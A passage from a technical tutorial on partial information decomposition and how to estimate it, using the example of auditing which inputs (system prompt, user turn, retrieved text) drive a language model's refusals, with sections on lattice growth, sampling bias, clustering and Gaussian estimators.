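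| All three together | 1 | The model refuses when an odd number of the sources contain a marker, which each does independently half of the time |

In each example, every group of sources gives either all of the information about whether the model refuses or none of it, so requiring the atoms to be non-negative is enough to place all of the information in one atom. In real prompts, some groups will usually give only part of the information.

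The labels form the redundancy lattice, which orders them by how easy the information is to get. Information available from any one source is at the bottom, and information that requires all three is at the top. A redundancy measure gives cumulative amounts, and the atoms are calculated by subtracting from the bottom up. For example, the redundancy between the system prompt and the other two sources taken together contains four atoms: what any source provides, what the system prompt shares only with the user turn, what it shares only with the retrieved text, and what it shares with the other two only when they are combined. The last atom equals the redundancy minus the other three.

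A third source also changes the meaning of a two-source result. Lyu and colleagues show that information that looks unique to the system prompt when compared only with the user turn splits into three atoms when the retrieved text is added. Only one of them is still unique to the system prompt. The retrieved text may also provide some of the rest alone, and some only together with the user turn.

The number of atoms soon becomes unmanageable. It equals a Dedekind number minus two, where the Dedekind numbers are a fast-growing sequence from combinatorics. The mutual informations supply one equation for each group of sources, and the definition of the measure has to settle everything else:

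| Sources | Atoms | Equations | Values that the definition must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 | 151 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 | 7,548 |

Williams and Beer already warned that nine variables (eight sources and a target) have more than $5\times10^{22}$ possible terms.

### Whether the parts still add up

In the log of three facts, an observer can get each fact from one source or from the other two together. If each fact contributes 1 bit to the atom with that label, the atoms add up to 3 bits, but the log contains only 2. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that the lattice itself causes the problem, whichever axioms a measure satisfies.

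The argument compares two systems, each with three sources and three groups of three bits. Within a group, each bit is the XOR of the other two, and each source holds one bit from each group. The target copies one bit from each group, each from a different source. Each copied bit is therefore available from one source alone or from the other two together, so both systems have 1 bit in each of the same three atoms. In the first system, the copied bits are independent, so the target holds 3 bits. In the second, one copied bit is the XOR of the other two, so the target holds only 2. No formula can recover the total information from the atoms, because the two systems have the same atoms but different totals.

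Lyu and colleagues conclude that a decomposition must also record how the pieces of the target relate to each other. When the target consists of exactly the three sources, they can correct the sum to 2 bits by leaving out one of the three linked atoms. They have no such correction for the general case, so they assign no redundancy to three or more sources in their work on Gaussian variables.

Matthias and colleagues defend the requirement that atoms add up to the mutual information. The atoms are supposed to divide it into exclusive and exhaustive parts, so if they do not add up to the total, at least one of them cannot mean what its name suggests, and the result is not a decomposition of mutual information. This view requires rejecting the 1-bit values in the argument of Lyu and colleagues, and existing measures do give different values. For the log of three facts, $I_{\min}$ gives 1 bit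 available from any one source and 1 bit available from any two. Shared exclusions spreads the information over seven atoms. Both sets add up to 2 bits.

The drawback is redundancy between independent sources, which the identity property was meant to prevent. The argument therefore rules out a lattice whose atoms simply record which sources can recover each piece of the target. It doesn't refute measures that define redundancy in another way, though it makes their atoms harder to interpret. Liardi and colleagues report a diagnosis by Rauh that partly explains the difficulty: the log contains one bit of redundancy that the sources do not share, and the lattice has no atom for it.

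### Ways round the growth

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, put the practical limit for a full decomposition at five sources and list several shortcuts that avoid computing one. A system prompt, a user turn and retrieved text are only three sources, so the full calculation is feasible. The harder problem is that 11 values depend on the definition used, so the shortcuts are still useful.

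One option is to merge two sources, such as the user turn and retrieved text, so that there are only four atoms again and researchers can use BROJA. Information unique to the system prompt then corresponds to a single atom of the original lattice, so merging suits an auditor who wants to know what the system prompt provides that nothing else does. The other three figures each combine several atoms. Nine of the 18 atoms become "unique" to the merged source, including what only the user turn has, what only the retrieved text has, and what those two provide only in combination. Four more become synergy, which mixes interactions between two sources with interactions among all three.

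Rauh and colleagues worked out how BROJA's values change when inputs are merged. Adding the retrieved text to the user turn can never increase the system prompt's unique information or reduce the redundancy, but it can raise or lower the synergy. In the XOR example, if the retrieved text only repeats the system prompt's department, the merge makes the synergistic bit unique to the merged source, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

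Researchers can also compute only some of the atoms. Information available from any of the three sources takes one redundancy calculation, and information unique to the system prompt takes one redundancy calculation and one subtraction. This saves work, but the values still depend on the measure, and a large atom outside the selection goes unnoticed. Decomposing every pair of sources and averaging the results can also miss information. When the model refuses on an odd number of markers, every pair of sources provides zero bits about the refusal, and only all three together provide any.

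Summary quantities avoid the choice of measure. O-information gives the overall balance between redundancy and synergy in a set of $n$ variables:

$$\Omega=(n-2)H(X_1,\ldots,X_n)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(X_i)-H(X_{-i})\right],$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all of the variables except $X_i$. Positive values mean that redundancy dominates. For two sources and a target it equals $R-S$, so redundancy and synergy can cancel, as they did in RdnXor. It also makes no distinction between sources and target. Suppose all three sources contain the same one of two equally common company names, and the model refuses at random half of the time. The O-information of the four variables is 1 bit, even though the sources say nothing about refusals.

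Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, offer two averages that do keep the target separate. (An earlier version called them Shannon invariants.) The average degree of redundancy is the number of individual sources that can provide a typical bit of the information, and the average degree of vulnerability is the number of sources whose loss would make that bit unavailable:

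$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\ldots,X_n;Y)},\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X_1,\ldots,X_n;Y)}.$$

If three sources carry the same notice, $\bar r=3$ and $\bar v=0$. If the model refuses when the number of markers is odd, $\bar r=0$ and $\bar v=3$. If only the user turn matters, both equal 1. The two averages are not opposites, since both are 0 for a code that any two of the three shares unlock, where no single share is sufficient or essential.

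These averages hold for every PID measure whose atoms add up, and the number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of sources. Gutknecht and colleagues calculated them for up to 2,048 sources. Because they are averages, a mixture of redundancy and synergy can look like purely unique information. For example, RdnXor and two separate bits both give $\bar r=\bar v=1$. Each vulnerability term also involves all the sources at once, which can make it hard to estimate from limited data.

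The last option is to sort synergy by the number of sources that must act together, which Lyu and colleagues do by extending their conditional-independence measure. For each group size $K$, they take all groups of $K$ sources, redraw each group independently given the target, and calculate how much uncertainty about the target remains. The synergy of order $K$ is the drop in uncertainty from groups of $K-1$ to groups of $K$. With three sources, this gives one figure for all the pairs together and one for the triplet, and either can be negative. The method doesn't identify which pair is responsible for the pairs' figure, and it gives no figure for redundancy across the full set.

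### Working with one fixed measure

The theorems do not make any particular measure's output inconsistent. BROJA gives one answer for each joint distribution of two sources and a target. A researcher who uses it throughout, with the same sources and target, can compare two models or two versions of a system prompt without contradiction. The theorems also concern all discrete distributions, and Matthias and colleagues note that the conflicting properties might all hold within a restricted class.

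The choice of measure determines which inferences a researcher loses. $I_{\min}$, MMI and BROJA all violate the chain rule, so researchers cannot safely add up these measures' redundancies about different parts of a model's response. Shared exclusions allows that addition, but its atoms can be negative, so not every atom can be read as an amount of information. The conditional-independence measure guarantees neither valid addition nor non-negative atoms.

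Violating the chain rule can have large effects. For the AND of a ban and a question, BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and no unique information. If the target is instead a log that also records the ban and the question, the redundancy falls to 0 and each source has 1 bit of unique information. Rauh and colleagues use the same AND function to show that a more detailed target can turn shared information into unique information. Two audits of the same model with the same measure could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its inputs because one kept a fuller log.

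## Estimating the parts from counts, categories and clusters

The calculations so far took every probability as given, but an auditor usually has only a log of conversations and must estimate the probabilities from it. This is easiest when each variable takes a few distinct values, such as which of five system prompts the assistant had or whether the model refused. Free text must first be sorted into categories or clusters.

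### From a log to four atoms

The plug-in approach treats the frequencies in a sample as if they were the true probabilities. Take the AND case again, in which the model refuses exactly when the system prompt bans a topic and the user asks about it. An auditor who doesn't know this rule collects 100 conversations and tabulates them:

| Ban | Question | Answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 23 | 0 |
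| No | Yes | 27 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 28 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 22 |

Dividing each count by 100 gives the estimated joint probabilities, from which the mutual informations can be calculated. The model refuses 22% of the time, so its refusals have an entropy of 0.760 bits. It never refuses when the system prompt has no ban and refuses 44% of the time when there is one, so knowing the system prompt leaves an average of 0.495 bits of uncertainty. The system prompt therefore gives 0.265 bits of information about refusal. The same calculation gives 0.274 bits for the user turn, and the two together give the full 0.760 bits.

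The last step is to choose a PID measure and solve the three equations. BROJA gives 0.265 bits of redundancy, 0.486 bits of synergy, 0.008 bits unique to the user turn and none unique to the system prompt. The true values are 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The 0.008 bits of unique information are sampling error, since the two sources play identical roles.

### BROJA as a convex programme

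Most of the measures described earlier need only a formula at this last step, but BROJA needs a search over distributions. The variables are the probabilities $q(x_1,x_2,y)$, one for each cell of the table. The search solves

$$\min_q\sum_{x_1,x_2,y}q(x_1,x_2,y)\log_2\frac{q(x_1,x_2,y)}{q(x_1,x_2)}$$

subject to

$$\sum_{x_2}q(x_1,x_2,y)=p(x_1,y),\qquad \sum_{x_1}q(x_1,x_2,y)=p(x_2,y),\qquad q\ge 0.$$

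As before, the constraints keep both source–target pairs unchanged. The objective is $-H_q(Y\mid X_1,X_2)$, so the search finds the distribution in which the two sources together leave the most uncertainty about the target. The constraints also fix $H(Y)$, so this distribution has the smallest possible mutual information between the pair of sources and the target. That minimum is called the union information, $I_\cup$, and it yields all four atoms:

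$$S=I(Y;X_1,X_2)-I_\cup,\qquad R=I(Y;X_1)+I(Y;X_2)-I_\cup,$$

$$U_1=I_\cup-I(Y;X_2),\qquad U_2=I_\cup-I(Y;X_1).$$

The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global. With 20 clusters for each source and four target classes, it has 1,600 variables and 160 equations.

The optimisation is difficult at the edge of the permitted region, where some probabilities are zero and the objective is not smooth. Makkeh, Theis and Vicente (2018), in *BROJA-2PID*, report that this causes numerical trouble even for state-of-the-art solvers. The solution can lie on that edge, as it does in the AND case.

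Their software, also called BROJA-2PID, avoids the trouble by giving each cell an extra variable that cannot exceed $q\log(q(x_1,x_2)/q)$ and maximising the sum of these variables. This makes the objective linear and moves all of the curvature into a standard set called the exponential cone, for which the ECOS solver has a dedicated algorithm. ECOS also solves a paired problem whose value bounds the answer from the other side. Users can check the quality of each result by looking at the difference between the two values, called the duality gap, which should be close to zero.

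Makkeh and colleagues tested the software on random tables with up to 18 values per variable, or 5,832 cells. Every run took less than 50 minutes on one core of a desktop processor, and at least 99% of the runs at each size reached the optimum. Failed runs were easy to notice because their duality gap was very large. Running time grew in proportion to the number of cells. At that rate, a table with 100 values per variable, or a million cells, could take up to six days.

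The CVX estimator in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) solves the same problem in a different form. It expresses the conditional entropy as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. General-purpose software recognises this form as convex, so users can choose between the solvers ECOS, SCS and MOSEK. Liang and colleagues found MOSEK, which is commercial, the fastest and most stable. They put the practical limit at about 100 values per variable. With 100 million samples or more, a cell that contains a single sample has such a small probability that all three solvers crash. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a newer estimator, LSMI, matches CVX's results orders of magnitude faster and gives values for individual samples.

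*MAXENT3D_PID* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) implements Chicharro's extension of BROJA to three sources. The software solves four minimisations, one for all three sources and one for each pair, while keeping each source's relationship with the target fixed. The extension can produce negative atoms, as one would expect from the conflict between the identity property and non-negativity. In tests, the software took less than a second on each random table, but these tables had at most 112 cells (two values for every variable except one source, which had up to 14). It took at most 100 seconds on tables in which the target copies three independent sources. These had up to 50 values per source, but nearly all of their cells are empty. Three sources with 20 clusters each and a four-class target would fill up to 32,000 cells, far more than the random tables tested.

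A table also grows quickly when each source has several features. Ten yes/no features give a source 1,024 possible values, so two such sources and a yes/no target need about two million cells. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes the same exponential growth for recordings of many neurons. Most auditors will have too few conversations to fill even a much smaller table.

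### Why small samples create false synergy

If a source and a target are independent, their true mutual information is zero. In a finite sample, however, some combinations will turn up more often than others by chance, and any such deviation makes the estimate positive. Averaging over many samples therefore does not cancel the errors.

The size of this estimation bias follows from a standard result in statistics. For independent variables and a large sample of $N$ conversations, the estimate multiplied by $2N\ln 2$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(|X|-1)(|Y|-1)$ degrees of freedom, where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of possible values. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so

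$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{(|X|-1)(|Y|-1)}{2N\ln 2}\text{ bits}.$$

Now take two sources with 20 clusters each and a target with four classes, all unrelated to one another, in a sample of 1,000 conversations. Each source alone appears to give

$$\frac{19\times 3}{2000\ln 2}=0.041\text{ bits}$$

about the target. The two together form a variable with 400 possible values, which appears to give

$$\frac{399\times 3}{2000\ln 2}=0.863\text{ bits}.$$

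The true value of every atom is zero, but the estimates imply that synergy exceeds redundancy by $0.863-2(0.041)=0.781$ bits. The three equations fix this difference, so it is the same for every PID measure. If no atom is negative, redundancy is at most 0.041 bits, and the false synergy is between 0.78 and 0.82 bits. A four-class target has at most 2 bits of entropy, so synergy would seem to explain about 40% of that maximum.

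The formula is rough at this sample size because each of the 400 combinations of clusters appears only 2.5 times on average. If all clusters and classes are equally common, the pair's expected estimate is actually about 0.91 bits. With 10,000 conversations, the formula is more reliable and the biases are ten times smaller, at 0.004 bits for each source and 0.086 bits for the pair. The resulting false synergy of about 0.08 bits is still enough to hide a weak real effect.

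In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in simulations with sources that do carry information. If each source has $m$ values and the target has $k$, the bias in synergy grows in proportion to $km^2/N$, and the bias in redundancy at most in proportion to $km/N$. This holds for BROJA because the union information depends only on the two source–target tables, which are small and need fewer samples to estimate. Synergy is the joint information minus the union information, so it contains nearly all of the error from the larger table of both sources and the target. Lorenz and colleagues also saw similar biases with $I_{\min}$ and MMI. In some simulations where redundancy was truly larger than synergy, small samples reversed the order. The bias in synergy was worst when the sources had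 little information about the target, which is when an auditor most needs to tell a small effect from none.

### Corrections and their limits

Panzeri and Treves (1996) proposed calculating the bias directly and subtracting it. In the example with 1,000 conversations, subtracting the formula's 0.863 bits from the expected 0.91 leaves an error of about 0.04 bits in the joint information. In real data, the auditor must also work out which empty cells are impossible and which are only unlikely, because impossible combinations add no bias.

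Quadratic extrapolation avoids that question. The auditor recomputes each atom on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve of the form

$$\hat I(N)=I+\frac{a}{N}+\frac{b}{N^2},$$

and takes $I$, the value for an infinitely large sample, as the corrected estimate.

The auditor can estimate the bias with a shuffled-data baseline. She randomly reassigns the outcomes among the conversations, which removes any real information the sources carry about them, and recomputes the atoms. She then subtracts the average over many shuffles from the original result. This works very well for the unrelated sources above, because the original data are already like shuffled data. When the sources are informative, it tends to subtract too much, because shuffled data contain less information and therefore have a larger bias.

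The spread of the shuffled values also shows whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. However, shuffling destroys redundant and unique information along with synergy, so the comparison tests whether the sources have any information about the target, not whether any of it is synergistic.

Lorenz and colleagues found that both corrections worked well when

$$N>4km^2,$$

which means more than four conversations for every cell. The small remaining error in synergy was mostly upward for extrapolation and downward for shuffling, so the two results give a reasonable range for the true value. A weighted combination of the two was the most accurate, and often still worked with smaller samples. With 512 samples and equal numbers of values for each variable, it gave accurate results for up to six values, compared with two when they made no correction.

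For two sources with 20 clusters each and four classes, the rule requires more than 6,400 conversations, so 1,000 are too few and 10,000 are enough. Three such sources would need 128,000 at four conversations per cell. Estimating ordinary mutual information can take fewer conversations. Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) recommend combining a shuffling procedure with another correction in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*. This combination gave unbiased estimates even with only as many trials per stimulus as there were possible responses, which corresponds to 1,600 conversations for the two sources here.

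Bootstrap intervals measure random error but don't remove bias. The auditor draws many new samples of $N$ conversations from the log, with replacement, and records how much each atom varies. Resampling adds to the bias, because each new sample repeats some conversations and omits others, which makes the table sparser. For the unrelated sources and 1,000 conversations, the whole interval for synergy would lie far above zero. Lorenz and colleagues tried using the shift between the original and resampled values as a correction, and found that it worked less well for discrete data than for Gaussian data. An interval is more useful if the auditor applies a bias correction within each resample.

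None of these methods helps when the log is unrepresentative. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* describes a clinical study by Choi and colleagues in which the available cases differed from those doctors would see in practice. The estimated unique diagnostic information in a chest X-ray was 5% when the analysis ignored this difference and 1.8% after reweighting.

The simplest remedy is to use fewer clusters. With 1,000 conversations and four classes, the rule allows at most seven per source. Liang and colleagues cite an older rule of thumb that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the sample size, or ten here. For a four-class target, the cube root satisfies the stricter rule only above 4,096 conversations. Using fewer clusters also discards distinctions between texts, which can change the atoms in ways that no bias correction can undo.

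### What clustering does to text

To cluster text, researchers first use a model to convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar passages. An algorithm such as k-means then sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of groups, and the group's number replaces the text in the table. Clustering cannot increase the true mutual information between the target and either source, or between the target and the pair, but it can increase or decrease the atoms because they are differences between these quantities.

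Suppose a company runs a programming assistant and a general assistant with equal traffic, and half of the messages to each contain the word "kill". On the programming assistant, the users who write it all want to kill a computer process, and the model answers. On the general assistant, they all want to kill a person, and the model refuses. The model answers all other messages. The full text of the user turn determines whether the model refuses, so it gives all 0.811 bits of information about refusal. The system prompt gives 0.311 of those bits, which are redundant. The other 0.5 bits are unique to the user turn, and there is no synergy.

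If the clustering puts every message containing "kill" into one group, the group no longer determines on its own whether the model refuses. The system prompt is also needed, which makes this another AND case. BROJA now gives 0.5 bits of synergy and nothing unique to the user turn. The total is still 0.811 bits, so checking it would not show that the clustering had changed the decomposition.

Other groupings cause different errors. If the clusters of retrieved documents reflect only their subject and ignore a notice that also appears in the system prompt, a redundant bit is counted as unique to the system prompt. If the clusters of user turns ignore which department's file the user wants, the synergy in the XOR example disappears from the estimate. Hand-assigned categories can cause the same errors.

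Liang and colleagues tested CVX on synthetic data with known structure. In one dataset, the label depended only on hidden variables that both sources contained, so all the information should have been redundant. They estimated the available information at 0.58 bits from the accuracy of the best model, but CVX estimated 0.16 bits of redundancy and 0.05 of synergy. It also estimated 0.05 bits of synergy in two mixed datasets built to have none, where its totals were 0.12 and 0.19 bits. Liang and colleagues attribute the low totals to clustering and warn that false synergy can be a large share of a small total. Clustering and small-sample bias could both have produced the false synergy, and Venkatesh and colleagues point out that the study did not examine bias.

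The results on real data are harder to accept. For two collections of yes/no questions about images, VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, Liang and colleagues clustered the image and question embeddings and applied CVX. They compared the results with those of BATCH, their neural-network estimator:

| Dataset | Estimator | Redundant | Unique to image | Unique to question | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
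| VQA 2.0 | CVX | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 | 6.58 |
| VQA 2.0 | BATCH | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| CLEVR | CVX | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 | 6.19 |
| CLEVR | BATCH | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Both estimators rank synergy highest, and Liang and colleagues advise using the values only to see which atom is largest. They attribute the differences between the estimators to information lost in clustering or in learning the representations. But the CVX total is above 6, while a yes/no answer holds at most 1 bit. Losing information cannot raise the total, so the CVX values cannot be bits of information about those answers. Synergy's share of the total for VQA 2.0 also differs, at 75% with CVX and 33% with BATCH.

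For their main set of benchmarks, Liang and colleagues used 20 clusters per source. A single setting cannot show how much of a result depends on the clustering, because more clusters both preserve more real distinctions and create more false synergy. For unrelated sources and a four-class target, the bias formula gives the following false excess of synergy over redundancy, in bits:

| Clusters per source | Cells | Excess with 1,000 conversations | Excess with 10,000 conversations | Conversations needed under the rule |
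|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.035 | 0.003 | More than 400 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.18 | 0.018 | More than 1,600 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 0.78 | 0.078 | More than 6,400 |
| 50 | 10,000 | Formula fails (5.2) | 0.52 | More than 40,000 |

An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with several numbers of clusters and report the atoms for each, along with the sample size, the correction and the shuffled baseline. Each number of clusters needs several runs, because k-means depends on a random starting point. If corrected synergy levels off as the clusters become finer, it is less likely to come from one particular grouping. If it keeps rising, the auditor can repeat the analysis on half of the conversations, which roughly doubles the bias but leaves real synergy about the same.

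## Estimating the parts from continuous, high-dimensional representations

Clustering turns each text into a category and can discard the distinction that determines whether a model refuses. We can instead keep the embeddings, or the model's internal activations, as lists of numbers. The target can also be a number, such as the log-odds of a refusal (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of refusing and the probability of answering). Two conversations then almost never have the same values, so we can't estimate probabilities by counting how often each value occurs, and every estimator has to make assumptions about how the values are distributed.

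### Information from covariances

The most common assumption is that the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian. Their joint distribution is then a multidimensional bell curve, which their means and covariances describe completely. The mutual information is a ratio of determinants:

$$I(X;Y)=\frac12\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_X\,\det\Sigma_Y}{\det\Sigma_{XY}},$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the covariance matrices of the source and the target, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance matrix of both together. A determinant measures how large a volume the values spread over, so the formula compares the volume that $X$ and $Y$ would fill if they were independent with the volume they really fill. For two single numbers with correlation $\rho$, it becomes

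$$I(X;Y)=\frac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.32 bits, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.74 bits.

Let two sources, the strictness of the system prompt $X_1$ and the riskiness of the request $X_2$, be independent, each with variance 1. Let the log-odds of a refusal be $Y=X_1+X_2+\text{noise}$, where the noise also has variance 1. The variance of $Y$ is 3, which falls to 2 when one source is known and to 1 when both are. Each source therefore gives $\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32=0.292$ bits about $Y$, and the pair gives $\tfrac12\log_2 3=0.792$ bits.

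As with categories, the three equations leave one number open. BROJA and the conditional-independence measure both keep the two source–target pairs and change only how the sources relate to each other. In this example, that freedom is a single number $c$, the correlation between the sources among conversations with the same log-odds. The joint information is

$$\frac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{1+c}\right).$$

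In the real system $c=-\tfrac12$, because if the log-odds are fixed, a stricter prompt implies a less risky request. The two measures choose different values:

| | $c$ | Joint information | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | −0.5 | 0.792 | | | |
| Conditional independence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| BROJA | 1 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0 | 0.5 |

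BROJA's zero in this example follows from a general result. As Venkatesh and colleagues explain, Barrett showed that BROJA gives the same atoms as MMI whenever the target is a scalar Gaussian variable. The less informative source then has no unique information, because for any decision about the target it is equivalent to the other source with extra noise added. Lyu and colleagues object that this confuses uniqueness with a ranking of the sources. An auditor who applies BROJA with a Gaussian method to the log-odds of a refusal will always find that at least one input has no unique information, whatever the conversations contain.

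BROJA and MMI can give different decompositions when the target has several components. In an example from Venkatesh and colleagues, the target has two independent parts, and each source contains both parts with added noise. When the first source's signal is three times as strong for one part as for the other, and the second source's is the reverse, each source carries 2.16 bits about the target. BROJA assigns 1 bit of redundancy, 1.16 bits of unique information to each source and 0.14 bits of synergy. MMI assigns 2.16 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 1.30 bits of synergy.

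Gaussian formulas detect only linear relationships. In a continuous version of the two-department example, the sign of $X_1$ gives the assistant's department and the sign of $X_2$ gives the department of the requested file. The log-odds of a refusal are positive exactly when the signs differ. If the signs and sizes are otherwise independent, every correlation is zero and a Gaussian method gives 0 bits for every atom, although the two sources together provide 1 bit, all of it synergistic under BROJA.

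A second difficulty is that mutual information becomes infinite when continuous sources determine a continuous target exactly. Venkatesh and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, but a language model normally computes its log-odds deterministically from the full input. A Gaussian estimate stays finite only because the linear fit is imperfect and the method treats its error as noise. The total then measures how well a linear formula predicts the log-odds, and it may grow each time the auditor adds coordinates of the embedding.

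### Searching for the BROJA solution

When the sources are embeddings, the single correlation $c$ becomes a matrix $C$. Each source is first rescaled so that its own noise is uncorrelated across coordinates and has variance 1. Each entry of $C$ is then the correlation, given the target, between a coordinate of one source and a coordinate of the other. Two 10-dimensional sources give 100 entries.

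Venkatesh and colleagues' method, which later authors call Tilde-PID, takes the covariance matrix of the sources and the target and returns the four BROJA atoms. It uses projected gradient descent to search for the $C$ that minimises the joint information. Each step moves $C$ in a direction that lowers this information. If the new $C$ can't be part of a valid covariance matrix, the method replaces it with a nearby one that can.

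Venkatesh and colleagues checked the method on systems whose atoms they could calculate by adding up the atoms of independent one-dimensional systems. Its relative errors were below one in a million with up to 128 dimensions per variable. They also simulated neural spike counts, which are not Gaussian, and estimated the covariances from a million samples. The resulting atoms were close to those computed from the true distribution, but the average value of each source there was a linear function of the target, so the test provides little evidence about how the method handles XOR-like relationships.

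One question remained open. The method considers only Gaussian candidates, and some other distribution with the same source–target pairs might have had even lower joint information. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, proved that none does, provided that each source–target pair is Gaussian. The proof has two steps:

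1. Take any candidate and replace it with the Gaussian distribution that has the same means and covariances. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with given covariances, so this replacement leaves at least as much uncertainty about the target once the sources are known. The joint information is therefore no higher.
2. The replacement is still a permitted candidate. Both source–target pairs were Gaussian to begin with, so their means and covariances fix them completely, and the replacement has not changed these.

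Tilde-PID's results are therefore exact BROJA values for Gaussian data, where Venkatesh and colleagues could claim only bounds.

Zhao and colleagues also made the search faster with an algorithm called Thin-PID. Write each source as $X_i=H_iY+N_i$, where $H_i$ is the strength of its signal and $N_i$ its noise, and stack $H_1$ and $H_2$ into one matrix $H$. Thin-PID minimises

$$\mathcal L(C)=\log\frac{\det(H\Sigma_YH^\top+\Sigma_N)}{\det\Sigma_N},\qquad \Sigma_N=\begin{bmatrix}I&C\\C^\top&I\end{bmatrix}.$$

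The gradient is the upper-right block of

$$(H\Sigma_YH^\top+\Sigma_N)^{-1}-\Sigma_N^{-1}.$$

Each entry of $C$ has its own step size, which grows while the gradient keeps the same sign and shrinks when the sign flips. After each step, a singular value decomposition separates $C$ into correlations between matched directions in the two sources. Thin-PID reduces any value above 1 to 1, the largest possible correlation, and then reassembles the matrix. In the example with strictness and riskiness, $C$ is the single number $c$. The information falls as $c$ rises, so $c$ increases until it reaches the cap of 1.

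Thin-PID works on the block $C$, while Tilde-PID has to decompose the whole noise matrix at each step. Thin-PID was more than ten times as fast when both sources had over 100 dimensions, and its numerical error stayed around or below $10^{-9}$ with up to 1,024 dimensions. That figure doesn't include error in the covariance matrix the user supplies, which is far larger with real data.

### Bias in Gaussian estimates

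A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ conversations makes the variables look more closely related than they are. Venkatesh and colleagues use a result by Cai and colleagues, which implies that the estimated entropy of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian variable is off by about

$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log_2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\text{ bits}.$$

(The formula printed in their paper lacks the factor of ½, but the definition of Gaussian entropy requires it.) The bias depends only on the sample size and the number of dimensions, so an auditor can calculate it without knowing the true covariances. For mutual information and a large sample, it comes to

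$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{d_X\,d_Y}{2n\ln 2}\text{ bits}.$$

This bias has the same form as the bias for counts, with numbers of dimensions in place of numbers of categories. But combining two sources adds their dimensions, whereas it multiplies their categories. With two unrelated 10-dimensional sources, a 10-dimensional target and 1,000 conversations, each source appears to give 0.073 bits and the pair appears to give 0.147. The joint figure is almost exactly the sum of the two, so the large false excess of synergy seen with counts does not arise. The decomposition still spreads the false 0.147 bits over the atoms in some way.

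Estimation is harder with full embeddings. Suppose each source has 4,096 coordinates, the target is a single number, and the auditor has 20,000 conversations. Sources unrelated to the target would appear to give 0.165 bits each and 0.380 bits together. With fewer conversations than coordinates, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the method fails. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore reduced each brain region in their recordings from mouse visual cortex to its top 10 or 20 principal components, the directions in which its activity varied most. An auditor could do the same with embeddings, but the directions in which they vary most need not be the ones that predict refusals.

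The formula gives the bias of the three mutual informations, but not of BROJA's union information, which determines how the mutual informations split into atoms. Venkatesh and colleagues reduce the union information by the same percentage as the joint information. For example, if correction lowers the joint information from 1 bit to 0.8 bits, they lower the union information by 20%. They then adjust the union information if an atom would otherwise be negative.

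The correction comes without a proof that it works. It was tested on five kinds of system with 10 and 20 dimensions per variable, with 100 samples drawn for each condition, and it brought most of the atoms close to their true values even when the samples were small. It did worst when both sources had mainly unique information, removing too much from the unique atoms and too little from redundancy and synergy. An auditor would face this case if system prompts and user turns influenced different aspects of a reply.

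### Closed formulas for many sources

The conditional-independence measure needs no search. For Gaussian variables, Lyu and colleagues turn each of its quantities into a ratio of determinants. Their redundancy for two sources is

$$R=\frac12\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_1\,\det\Sigma_2}{\det\Gamma},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the joint covariance matrix of the two redrawn sources. Its diagonal blocks are $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, and its off-diagonal block is $\Sigma_{1Y}\Sigma_Y^{-1}\Sigma_{Y2}$, the covariance that the sources have only because both relate to the target. In the example with strictness and riskiness this covariance is 1/3, which gives the 0.085 bits in the table above.

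The same approach works for any number of sources. It gives the unique information of each source compared with all the others, the total synergy, and the synergy of each order. It takes a single covariance matrix, and the target can have several dimensions.

The synergy terms can be negative because the method treats shared noise as if it were independent. Suppose two sources each measure the target with nearly the same noise, and the noise has the same variance as the target. Together they give about 0.5 bits, no more than one of them alone. After the method redraws them independently, their noises differ, so averaging the two removes some of the noise and the redrawn pair gives 0.79 bits. Synergy is the original pair's information minus the redrawn pair's, or −0.29 bits.

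Higher orders have the same problem. For fifth-order synergy among five sources, the five redrawn groups of four act as five separate observations of the target, which can easily give more information than the single real observation of all five sources. Lyu and colleagues rule out negative values when the remaining covariance of the target does not increase in any direction as the groups become larger.

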